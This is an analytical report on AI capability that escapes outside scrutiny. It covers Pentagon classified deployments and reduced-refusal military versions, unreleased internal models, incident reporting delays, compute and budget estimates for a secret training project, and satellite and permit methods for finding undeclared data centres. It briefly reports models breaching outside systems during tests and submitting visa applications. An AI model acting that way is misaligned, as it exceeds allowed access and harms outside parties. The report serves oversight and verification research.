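On 1 May 2026 the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the War Department) announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on its classified networks. The companies were SpaceX (which had merged with xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover networks that hold secret data (Impact Level 6) and those with the highest classification (called Impact Level 7, though the name is not fully official). The department did not name any model, version or test in the announcement. Some companies were still finalising the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), and officials did not say when the models would arrive.

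Some of the eight agreements may not involve a hidden model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it was unclear which AI products the contracts covered. Nvidia mainly sells chips but has also released open models. If the military uses one of those, outsiders can download and test the original, but not a version the military has modified.

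#### Refusals

The best evidence of a difference between military and public versions of AI models concerns refusals. The Intercept (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of paperwork, much of it heavily redacted, on contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. It reported that the documents show the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a custom version with "minimal refusal rates", though the request doesn't prove that OpenAI delivered one.

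When OpenAI agreed to a classified deployment in February, it wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it was not providing "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It said it would run the models in the cloud behind its own safeguards, with cleared OpenAI staff involved. This is compatible with the Pentagon's request, since a model could refuse fewer military tasks and still have safety training and filters. But OpenAI is a party to the contract, and outsiders cannot inspect the deployment to check its account.

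Google seems to have accepted looser terms. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. OpenAI also claimed that other developers had reduced or removed guardrails for national security work, but it competes with those developers and didn't name them.

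The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* reported, citing Reuters, that early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed companies to put their models on classified networks without the usual usage restrictions. These restrictions are contract rules on what the customer may do, and lifting them does not by itself change what the model will refuse.

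At least one classified version probably refuses less often than its public counterpart. The reports do not establish how much less often, or whether the difference extends to dangerous tasks such as building exploits. A model that answers more questions about targeting may still refuse to build an exploit.

#### Training on classified data

The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that in March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing a plan for AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then the models had only been able to read such data, whereas training on it would change their weights. An accredited data centre would hold a copy of the model and the data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance.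 Before using any classified data, officials planned to test how well models performed with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

A defence official told MIT Technology Review (2026) that he or she expects the training to make models more accurate and effective at certain tasks, but the reported remarks include no measurements. The Pentagon could provide some by publishing scores from before and after training in the satellite-image trial. The report describes a plan, so it is not evidence that any company has trained a model this way.

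If the plan went ahead, published tests would be less reliable evidence of what the military version can do, and outside testing would become harder. The model's weights could retain intelligence reports, which a tester might extract with the right questions. The Pentagon would then have a security reason to let only cleared people test the model, even for abilities unrelated to the secret data.

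#### The "military-tuned" models of September

DefenseScoop described models that the Pentagon was deploying in September as "military-tuned". The versions with the fullest public description are not on classified networks. On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a version of xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that both are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data.

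Pentagon officials described ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs", and TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* called the ChatGPT and Grok products "custom variants". Neither phrase shows that anyone changed the weights. An ordinary model in a secure environment could also offer the features that officials listed for ChatGPT Mil, such as chat, files and projects. The tailoring could mean fine-tuning or just different instructions and settings.

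Descriptions of the tools are also hard to interpret. In May the War Department reported that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil. Four months later, the official who preferred Claude at home could not build any. The official may have had different access from those staff, or may have meant something different by "agent" than the department did, so a checker needs a list of what the software can do.

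Even less is public about the versions on classified networks. On 10 September Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other suppliers. He also said, Vincent reported, that users of Palantir's military system Maven had seen "newer versions" of ChatGPT and preferred them. Michael did not identify those versions, so an outsider cannot tell which system card to consult. The May announcement also specifies no limits on how long the models may run or how many attempts they may make.

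Other documents fill few of these gaps. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* describes a White House budget office memo under which some suppliers may have to disclose fine-tuning and filters they add to another company's model. The memo does not apply to national security systems, but it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. A July letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information" about contractual guardrails.

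The Pentagon may learn about coming models early. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reported that the 2025 contracts scheduled the companies to brief it on risks from their next models, to avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, doubted the claim in the contracts that the companies were good at forecasting such risks. If she is right, the briefings could miss the most important abilities.

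### Models that stay inside the company

Company staff may also use a model that no published test covers. Stix and colleagues argue that the most advanced AI systems will first exist inside AI companies, and that some may never be released. A company that automates its own AI research can build the next model sooner, which gives it a reason to keep its best system from competitors. The internal version of a public model may also have different safeguards and wider permissions, so its tools and refusals can differ even if the weights are the same.

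The argument was largely a forecast. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders knew little about internal use, and that no public evidence showed whether companies applied less scrutiny to it. Companies also have a strong reason to release their models, because customers pay for them.

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, argues that testing a powerful model just before release can be too late. That timing works for a car because most of the danger begins when customers drive it. But thieves could steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, employees could misuse the model in secret, and the model itself could pursue goals that nobody intended while working as an agent. METR therefore wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

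The Hugging Face incident supports part of this argument, because one of the OpenAI models involved had never been released publicly. It shows that a model can harm outsiders before they can use it, but it is not evidence about theft or misuse by employees.

That unnamed model also fits the forecast that some systems will only ever be used in-house, because OpenAI deactivated it without releasing it. It is unknown whether OpenAI held it back because of its abilities. It may have been an experiment that the company never meant to sell.

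The gap between internal use and release is easier to measure for Astra. OpenAI staff were working with it by 7 August, when the company paused some of that work, and the release began on 3 September. The gap was at least 27 days, and probably longer, since the work had started before the pause. During that time outsiders could read the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not cover the stronger model OpenAI was using.

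Some models reach a government before they reach the public. On 1 May Breaking Defense wrote that the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos, which was not yet publicly available. This falls outside the primer's definition of internal deployment because the NSA did not develop the model, but as with internal deployment, outside researchers cannot try a strong model that is in use. In December Anthropic credited unreleased Claude models with its cryptography results, but it is not known how long staff had been using them.

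Outsiders would not necessarily learn the results sooner if models were tested earlier. METR accepted that secrecy gives a model some protection, and compared a dangerous capability to a software flaw, which a responsible finder does not announce at once. Stix and colleagues proposed preparing a system card before internal use, but sharing it only with selected company staff and government agencies. California's confidential summaries of internal risk already work in a similar way. These measures would help the people responsible for safeguards, but independent researchers might still have to wait for the model's release.

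### How long companies take to report without classification

Companies can take months to report an incident even when no secrecy law stops them. OpenAI had an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached outside systems during tests. The earliest breach was in April, 91 to 120 days before the disclosure.

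The figures are not quite comparable, because OpenAI's is the time taken to tell a government and Anthropic's is the time taken to tell the public. Both start from the event, so they include the time the company took to notice it. In the case of the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted, most of the delay was in detection.

These delays are only a rough guide to how long a threshold report would take. A developer plans its capability tests and waits for the results, so it may notice a crossing much sooner than it would notice a stray action by an agent. OpenAI's first warning about Astra, for example, took only a day.

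Other differences could make a report of a threshold crossing slower than a report of a break-in. The victim of a break-in may notice the damage and announce it first, but when a model builds an exploit in a sealed test, nobody outside has anything to report. A break-in also happens on a particular date, whereas a model gains an ability at some unknown time before a test reveals it, so even a prompt report may come long after the crossing.

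The known delays also come only from incidents that companies eventually disclosed. Incidents that nobody noticed or reported have no end date and can't be included in the average, so the true average delay is probably longer.

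## Estimating what a secret frontier project would need

Even a secret project needs chips, electricity and money. An outsider can estimate how much of each a training run would take, then judge how large a data centre to look for and whether a given budget could have paid for the run.

### From FLOP to chips, days, power and money

The calculation starts with the amount of compute used for training. No public estimate exists for the closed frontier models of 2026, whose developers keep the weights private, so this example is based on an older model. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that xAI's Grok 3, the largest known training run at the time, used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The example here uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the threshold at which California's SB 53 begins to apply, though training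 Astra may have taken much more.

The length of the run is:

days = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 86,400)

Suppose the project has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which analysts often use as a unit of AI computing power. Each can do about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, but chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so the example assumes they achieve 40% of that. Together they do 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and finish a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

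A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, according to Berg and Ho, or 1,275 watts per chip. At that rate, the whole cluster would draw about 130 MW and use about 450 GWh over 145 days. Cooling and other losses would add roughly another 10%.

Berg and Ho assume that a dollar buys 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second of H100 capacity, which implies about $45,000 per chip and $4.5 billion for 100,000 chips. They assume that hardware makes up 80% of the total cost of ownership, so the cluster would cost about $5.7 billion in total. If the chips last four years, the run uses a tenth of their life, so a project that could share or rent the cluster would pay closer to $560 million.

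A run ten times larger needs ten times as many chip-days, and the project can choose how to divide them between chips and days.

| Run | Chips | Days | Power | Energy | Cost of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 145 | 130 MW | 450 GWh | $5.7 billion |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP, same length | 1,000,000 | 145 | 1.3 GW | 4,500 GWh | $57 billion |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP, slower | 300,000 | 480 | 380 MW | 4,500 GWh | $17 billion |
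| 5 × 10^27 FLOP, same chips | 100,000 | 1,450 | 130 MW | 4,500 GWh | $5.7 billion |

The last row is hardly practical because the run would take almost four years. By then the chips would be near the end of their assumed life and the model would probably be out of date. But the third row shows that a project could cut its power demand by more than two-thirds by training for longer.

Several of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of two. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, for example, so a project that trained with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers could halve the time. Newer chips also do more per dollar and per watt than the H100. Other omissions make the estimate too low, because it covers one successful run and leaves out failed runs, smaller experiments, staff and the extra cost of a secure building. The estimate is good enough to distinguish a project that needs 10 MW from one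 that needs a gigawatt, but not 100 MW from 150 MW.

### What the published budgets could pay for

The United States publishes the totals of its two intelligence budgets. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave $78.1 billion to the National Intelligence Program, which pays for agencies such as the CIA and the NSA (ExecutiveGov, *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*). It gave $30.9 billion to the Military Intelligence Program, which pays for intelligence that supports military operations (ExecutiveGov, *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*).

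The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which lists its research and development spending, also has a single line for secret research, "Classified Programs". That line comes to $37.2 billion for 2026. The request for 2027 is $58.7 billion, out of $343.7 billion for all defence research.

| Published total | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 | $5.7 billion cluster as share of 2026 | $57 billion cluster as share of 2026 |
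|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Program | $78.1 billion | $81.9 billion | 7% | 73% |
| Military Intelligence Program | $30.9 billion | $50.0 billion | 18% | 184% |
| Classified defence research | $37.2 billion | $58.7 billion | 15% | 153% |

Any of the three budgets could have covered the smaller cluster, especially if the government spread the purchase over several years, but buying the larger one in a single year would have meant displacing most of the budget's normal spending. A million-chip project would therefore need new money, and someone comparing the totals from year to year might notice the increase.

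The totals can also rule out some places to hide a project. The Army's share of the classified research request is $512 million, less than a tenth of the cost of the smaller cluster.

Published budget totals do not show what the money is for. The 2027 request would increase classified research spending by $21.5 billion, enough for almost four of the smaller clusters, but the money could equally go to satellites, aircraft or missiles. The Space Force alone wants to raise its classified spending from $6.6 billion to $17.3 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the total intelligence request in *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), but ruled out publishing any of the classified figures that make up that total.

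An outsider also cannot simply add the three totals. The 2027 Air Force budget includes $52.3 billion that the service will pass to other agencies, some of it for secret intelligence programmes, so the same dollar may appear in both a defence total and an intelligence total. Even the government's own records are imperfect. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has just failed its ninth audit. None of these figures helps in judging what China or another state could afford.

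A secret project might not need secret funding. The Pentagon's public 2027 budget request includes $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The money would buy AI supercomputers and build data centres at several sites, all accredited to hold the most sensitive intelligence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, gives $46 billion over several years. The $29.5 billion for 2027 is about five times the cost of the smaller cluster. If the Pentagon built these sites, outsiders would know that the chips existed but not what they were running.

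Congress may not provide the money. The request relied on a separate $350 billion spending bill, which the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said in November was "not going to happen". Senators have proposed moving nearly $69 billion of that bill into the ordinary defence budget, but it is unclear whether that includes the AI Arsenal.

The government can also rent capacity from companies. Oracle says its government cloud supports AI for Top Secret work and special access programs (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the defence contractor Leidos plan to run an AI cloud for US intelligence and defence in accredited data centres (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). Amazon Web Services and NVIDIA plan federal "AI factories" with 100,000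 chips (Edwards, 2026, *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*). The worked example uses the same number of chips, and current chips are more powerful than H100s.

None of this is evidence of secret training. Most of the capacity would probably go to running commercial models for government staff. The government now has ordinary reasons to build a large classified data centre, so the existence of one is weak evidence of a secret project.

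### A national project on the scale of Apollo

Berg and Ho estimated the largest project the US government could plausibly mount. They assumed that it would pool the private sector's AI chips and spend about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project (0.4%) or the Apollo programme (0.8%) did at its peak, which today would be about $122 billion or $244 billion a year. They concluded that such a project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the size of Grok 3's run and 400 times that of the worked example.

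The first of the two estimation methods starts with the budget. A government that spent $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% of it going to hardware, could do 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. This assumes that chip performance per dollar improves by 30% a year and that the chips run at 40% utilization using 8-bit numbers.

The second method extrapolates the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers and gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s. Berg and Ho estimate the resulting run at about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, but the first method's assumptions would give 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, which is closer to their headline figure.

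Berg and Ho put the power demand at 7.4 GW, compared with New York City's average of 5.7 GW. The United States already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use its emergency powers over industry to direct electricity and equipment to the project. They therefore expected chips to run short before power did.

The power figure may be too low. Berg and Ho assume that the chips run at 40% of their peak arithmetic rate, and seem to have reduced the power in proportion. But a chip running at that rate can still draw much more than 40% of its full power. Without the reduction, the figure would be about 18 GW, and power would be a much harder constraint.

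Berg and Ho raise other doubts themselves. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project, but it would also disrupt the chip supply. The project's own demand could push up prices. Developers normally scale up training runs in steps, using trial runs to find problems first, and more money cannot shorten all of that work. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than expected.

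Berg and Ho left open how secret the project would be, but it is hard to see how one of this size could be secret. Each year it would spend about three times the National Intelligence Program's budget, and it would take most of the country's AI chips from companies and their customers. The estimate is best treated as an upper limit on what a government could do openly. A secret project has to stay small enough to disguise its spending and chip purchases.

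### Whether a secret project could lead

A secret project would lead if its model were more capable than any the public could see. Leading companies already have such a lead for short periods, as OpenAI did for at least 27 days before it released Astra. Getting one would be much harder for a government project that worked apart from those companies.

The shortage of chips inside the intelligence agencies is the most direct evidence. Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*, an Italian account of New York Times reporting, says that in May 2026 the White House approved a classified request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies. The agencies had too few chips to test or use the newest versions of models such as ChatGPT on classified networks. Even with the money, they faced a long wait while Amazon and other suppliers built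 secure data centres with enough electricity and liquid cooling.

An agency that struggles to run the best commercial models is unlikely to be training better ones. But a separate programme could have had first claim on the available chips, and the officials who complained of a shortage might not have known about it. The report is fairly good evidence against a lead at the CIA or the NSA in early 2026, and weaker evidence against one elsewhere in the government.

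Talent would be another obstacle. Much of the knowledge of how to train a frontier model is practical and belongs to people who have done it recently, most of them at a few companies. A secret project would have to hire them, get them security clearances and persuade them to stop publishing. It could train its own staff instead, but they would repeat mistakes the companies had already learned from.

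A secret project would also need computing power for experiments. Researchers test ideas in small runs before they commit to a large one, so a project with only enough chips for its final run would have to guess at many decisions that its competitors could test. Commercial developers can spread the cost of experiments over millions of paying customers, whose requests and complaints also show them where a model fails. A secret project would have few users and would learn about such failures more slowly.

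User data matters less for some dangerous abilities. An attack on a computer system either works or doesn't, so a project can score its model's attempts automatically, without user feedback. An intelligence agency may also have unpublished software flaws and records of past operations to train on. A secret project could therefore lead in cyberattack while well behind in general ability. Governments have kept narrower technical leads secret before.

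The government could avoid most of these obstacles by working inside a leading company, which already has the staff, chips and data. The hidden model would then be an unreported version of the company's own model. Berg and Ho estimate that just pooling the country's existing AI computing power would give the largest project four to five times as much as it had before. But involving more companies would also mean that more people knew about the project.

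A separate secret project probably does not lead the public frontier in every area, but it could cross a capability threshold without leading. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity depends on what a model can do to hardened targets, so a model that reached it in 2028 would meet the same conditions that Astra met in 2026.

Being late makes a secret project much cheaper and reduces some of the danger. By 2028 defenders would have had two years to use models like Astra to find and repair flaws, and safety researchers would know that such an ability was possible. But they would not know that this government had it, what safeguards the government used, or whether anyone had checked the model for unintended behaviour.

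### How efficiency lowers the bar

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, through better training methods, model designs and data. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a project that starts *t* years later and trains for the same 145 days needs:

chips = 100,000 ÷ *r*^*t*

The table applies this to the worked example after two years. It keeps the H100 and its price fixed, so all the savings come from methods and data.

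| Yearly gain | FLOP needed | Chips | Power | Cost of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10^26 | 100,000 | 130 MW | $5.7 billion |
| 2 times | 1.25 × 10^26 | 25,000 | 32 MW | $1.4 billion |
| 3 times | 5.6 × 10^25 | 11,000 | 14 MW | $630 million |
| 6 times | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2,800 | 4 MW | $160 million |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold each year, the training run would cost less than 1% of the National Intelligence Program's budget. It would also use less than California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, although the model would be as capable as an earlier one trained with well over that amount. If the compute needed fell sixfold each year, the run would be only slightly above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

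The rates are very uncertain, and the error compounds. Rates of 3 and 6 times a year differ by a factor of two after one year, four after two years and eight after three. The project in the 2-times row would still need a cluster big enough to fill one of a country's more noticeable buildings, while the project in the 6-times row would fit in a modest data centre.

The rate is uncertain partly because it depends on what researchers measure. A method that makes a model better at predicting text may do less for its ability to plan a long cyberattack. Some improvements also work only at large scale, so a small project would gain less from them than the average rate implies. Companies also keep many of their best methods secret, so a project that relied on published research would improve more slowly than the companies unless it hired their staff or obtained their methods in some other way.

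Better hardware would add to these gains. Berg and Ho assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, so if the project could get new chips, the power figures in the table would fall by almost half after two years.

Spreading a run over several sites makes each site smaller still. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several data centres with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. At the H100's power draw, each site would need only about 6 MW. The run with 11,000 chips would fit in three such sites, and the original example would need twenty. Scher and Thiergart count progress in algorithms and in distributed training among the core difficulties of checking whether a state is complying with an AI agreement. Both make it harder to find a project by looking for its buildings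 and power lines.

More efficient training helps a project that follows the frontier far more than one that aims to lead it. The leading companies have the same methods or better ones, and they can use the compute they save to train a stronger model instead of training the same model with less. A secret project with 11,000 chips might match the frontier of two years earlier and still be just as far behind the current one.

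### Starting from a finished model

The estimate depends most on the assumption that the project trains its model from scratch. If it starts with a finished model, someone else has already done most of the computation. A developer could supply the weights under contract, or the project could download an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) or use stolen weights. The Pentagon's plan to train companies' models on classified data would start from finished models.

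If the further training takes 1% as much computation as the original run, the project would need 1,000 H100s for 145 days, about 1.3 MW of power and a cluster worth $57 million. The 1% is only an illustration, since the real share depends on how far the starting model is from the threshold. If the model is just below it, a little training on the right tasks might be enough, or better tools might be enough without any training. If the model is far too weak, a small amount of fine-tuning is unlikely to be enough.

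The saving therefore depends on which models the project can get. A project that adapts an open-weight model is limited by the quality of the best published weights, but it needs nobody's permission and leaves no contract as evidence. A government that adapts the best commercial model may start much closer to the threshold, but some of the developer's staff would probably know about the project.

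Reinforcement learning can add back some of the computation. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Every attempt uses computation, and most may fail.

A rough calculation shows how quickly this grows. A model needs about two FLOP per parameter (one of the numbers in its weights) to write a token (a short piece of text), and about six more per parameter to learn from it. A model that uses 200 billion parameters at a time would therefore need about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per token. Training it on a million tasks, with 50 attempts at each and 100,000 tokens per attempt, would take about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.6% of the compute in the original example.

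If the tasks were longer and each attempt took a million tokens, the total would be 8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 16%. That would require 16,000 chips running for 145 days and about 20 MW of power. The true need could be higher, because chips usually reach a smaller share of their peak speed when generating text than when training on it. Long tasks also take time that adding chips cannot eliminate. Astra needed 29 hours for its first working attack on the browser, so if a model were trained on tasks of that length, each attempt would take more than a day to produce a result.

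Finally, the project may want to run the model on a large scale. Suppose that each copy writes 50 tokens per second and that the chips reach 10% of their peak speed. One H100 could do the arithmetic for about five copies. An experiment like OpenAI's, with up to 64 helper agents, would need a dozen or so chips for the arithmetic, although a large model may need more just to hold its weights in memory. A hundred thousand agents working around the clock would need 20,000 chips and about 26 MW, more than the 14 MW needed to train the model from scratch two years later at the 3-times rate.

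The intelligence agencies' request for $9 billion of chips fits this pattern. They wanted to use models that companies had already trained, but their request still exceeded the cost of the whole cluster in the worked example. Building an arsenal of attacks or watching thousands of networks at once would take a lot of computing power for as long as the work went on. But crossing a threshold requires only one capable model and enough chips to run it, so the hardest project to find is one that adapts an existing model and uses it sparingly.

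## Searching for undeclared data centres and chips

A project that trains a frontier model from scratch needs a large building, a steady supply of electricity and thousands of chips, and outsiders can search for all three. The aim is to find undeclared compute, meaning AI chips or data centres that nobody has reported to the body responsible for tracking them. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would create such a body. For now, most published searches come from researchers using public sources, and intelligence agencies may be able to find more.

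### Satellite and infrared images

A data centre turns almost all of its electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organisation finds and measures AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

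The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at ten metres per pixel, which is enough to see cleared land and new buildings. An analyst needs pixels of about 30 centimetres or less to count cooling fans. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Even at $15, imaging a country the size of France once would cost about $8 million, and analysts would still have to search the images.

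Searchers avoid most of that cost by starting from a lead. Epoch AI read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land, and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. A secret project would give searchers fewer such leads.

The Federation of American Scientists used images to check companies' claims about two sites they had already announced. In October 2024 Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman that would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Another image, from five months before the site was announced, already shows fenced construction yards, but an analyst at the time would have had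 no reason to expect a data centre.

The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, where the company had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in early 2025 showed 35. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra ones. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

The study focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and it warns that analysts may be unable to identify even these unless they know where to look, because the buildings can be too generic. False alarms are also possible. A large pale building may be a warehouse, though analysts can often recognise one by its trucks and loading bays, and a substation beside a data hall may serve a neighbouring site.

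Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) are more optimistic. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory on enforcing international AI agreements, they estimate that satellites can detect data centres as small as about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Their main evidence is a test of a program that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres. The program recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that size.

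Four sites is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis. They also don't report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country. They argue that cooling towers would be anomalous on a building small enough for 10,000 chips, since only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have one. But 3% of a million buildings is 30,000 candidates. Looking for the tall, ground-mounted towers of a data centre would narrow the list, though it is unclear by how much. The two size limits are compatible if 10 MW is the smallest data centre an analyst can recognise in a given image and 50 to 100 MW is closer to the smallest an analyst can find in practice.

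Infrared images show heat, so they could help to tell whether a finished building is in use. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for this. Satellite images have usually been too coarse. Landsat-8's thermal images, for example, have a resolution of 100 metres. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, reaches 3.5 metres, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests testing whether that is sharp enough to show heat from roofs, chillers and substations. Until someone does, nobody can reliably say how small a data centre infrared could detect. A hot roof is also weak evidence of a data centre by itself, because factories and power stations are warm too.

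### From fans to computing power

Epoch AI turns the cooling equipment in an image into an estimate of power. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, its researchers worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead corrects for other sources of heat, such as lights and power supplies. The researchers calculate the whole facility's power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless they have better information.

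A Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling. Since cooling capacity lies between IT power and total power, the computers can draw between 175 and 210 MW.

The last step is to divide IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. The result depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s. An analyst who assumed it held H100s would have overestimated that capacity at about 117,000, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt. The estimate also shows that outsiders can work out the size of a large site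 in China, although Huawei was not hiding this one and the researchers could use company disclosures.

Specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, but in practice the errors have been smaller. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's prediction was between 77% and 118% of it. These results may overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers tuned it on the same reference data. They expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time.

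Larger errors come from misreading the equipment. When Epoch's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 GW. They noticed the error because that was far too much for a building of that size, but they might have missed a smaller one. Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips, are a blind spot because they have no obvious fans outside. The researchers expect this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

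The survey began with 13 large American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. As of November 2025, it covered an estimated 15% of all the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the coverage at 44%, across 86 sites, by September 2026. By 3 December, it was 46%.

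The other 54% is mostly compute the survey hasn't covered, and little of it is necessarily secret. The researchers start with the largest sites, generally leave out those that opened before 2024, and are still expanding outside the United States. Coverage tripled in about a year largely because they looked at more places. They also warn that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. The 90% confidence interval for the coverage figure runs from 30% to 79%, so the survey cannot show how much compute, if any, someone is hiding.

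### Building permits

Permits can reveal a data centre before there is anything to photograph. In the United States, companies normally need an air quality permit for diesel backup generators, and the application lists the number of generators and their power. It may also include the address, the owner and blueprints. Many local governments publish these documents online, so searching for them mainly takes time.

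The sources give no minimum size for this method because the minimum depends on local rules. Backup generator capacity is often about equal to a site's peak power, but some of the largest AI data centres now have much less, so an analyst who relied on generators alone would underestimate their power. Permits can also lead to overestimates, because companies sometimes cancel or shrink projects after getting one.

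Epoch AI compares several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of power per building, between 139 and 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. A secret government project would probably leave much less evidence. Countries vary widely in what they publish, and a government that wants to hide a building may be able to keep its paperwork out of public databases.

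### Electricity records

Most commercial buildings use more electricity by day than at night. A data centre's use is high and nearly constant, a pattern an electricity company can see in its records.

A utility can easily notice a 10 MW site, but it is hard to tell whether the site is a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals can also run around the clock. So can cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137 with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW. At 1 MW, similar customers also include hotels, cold stores and telephone exchanges.

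An outside researcher can rarely do this analysis, because it requires the utility's cooperation, which a hostile state is unlikely to give. Utility records also miss sites that generate their own power, which is becoming normal for commercial data centres.

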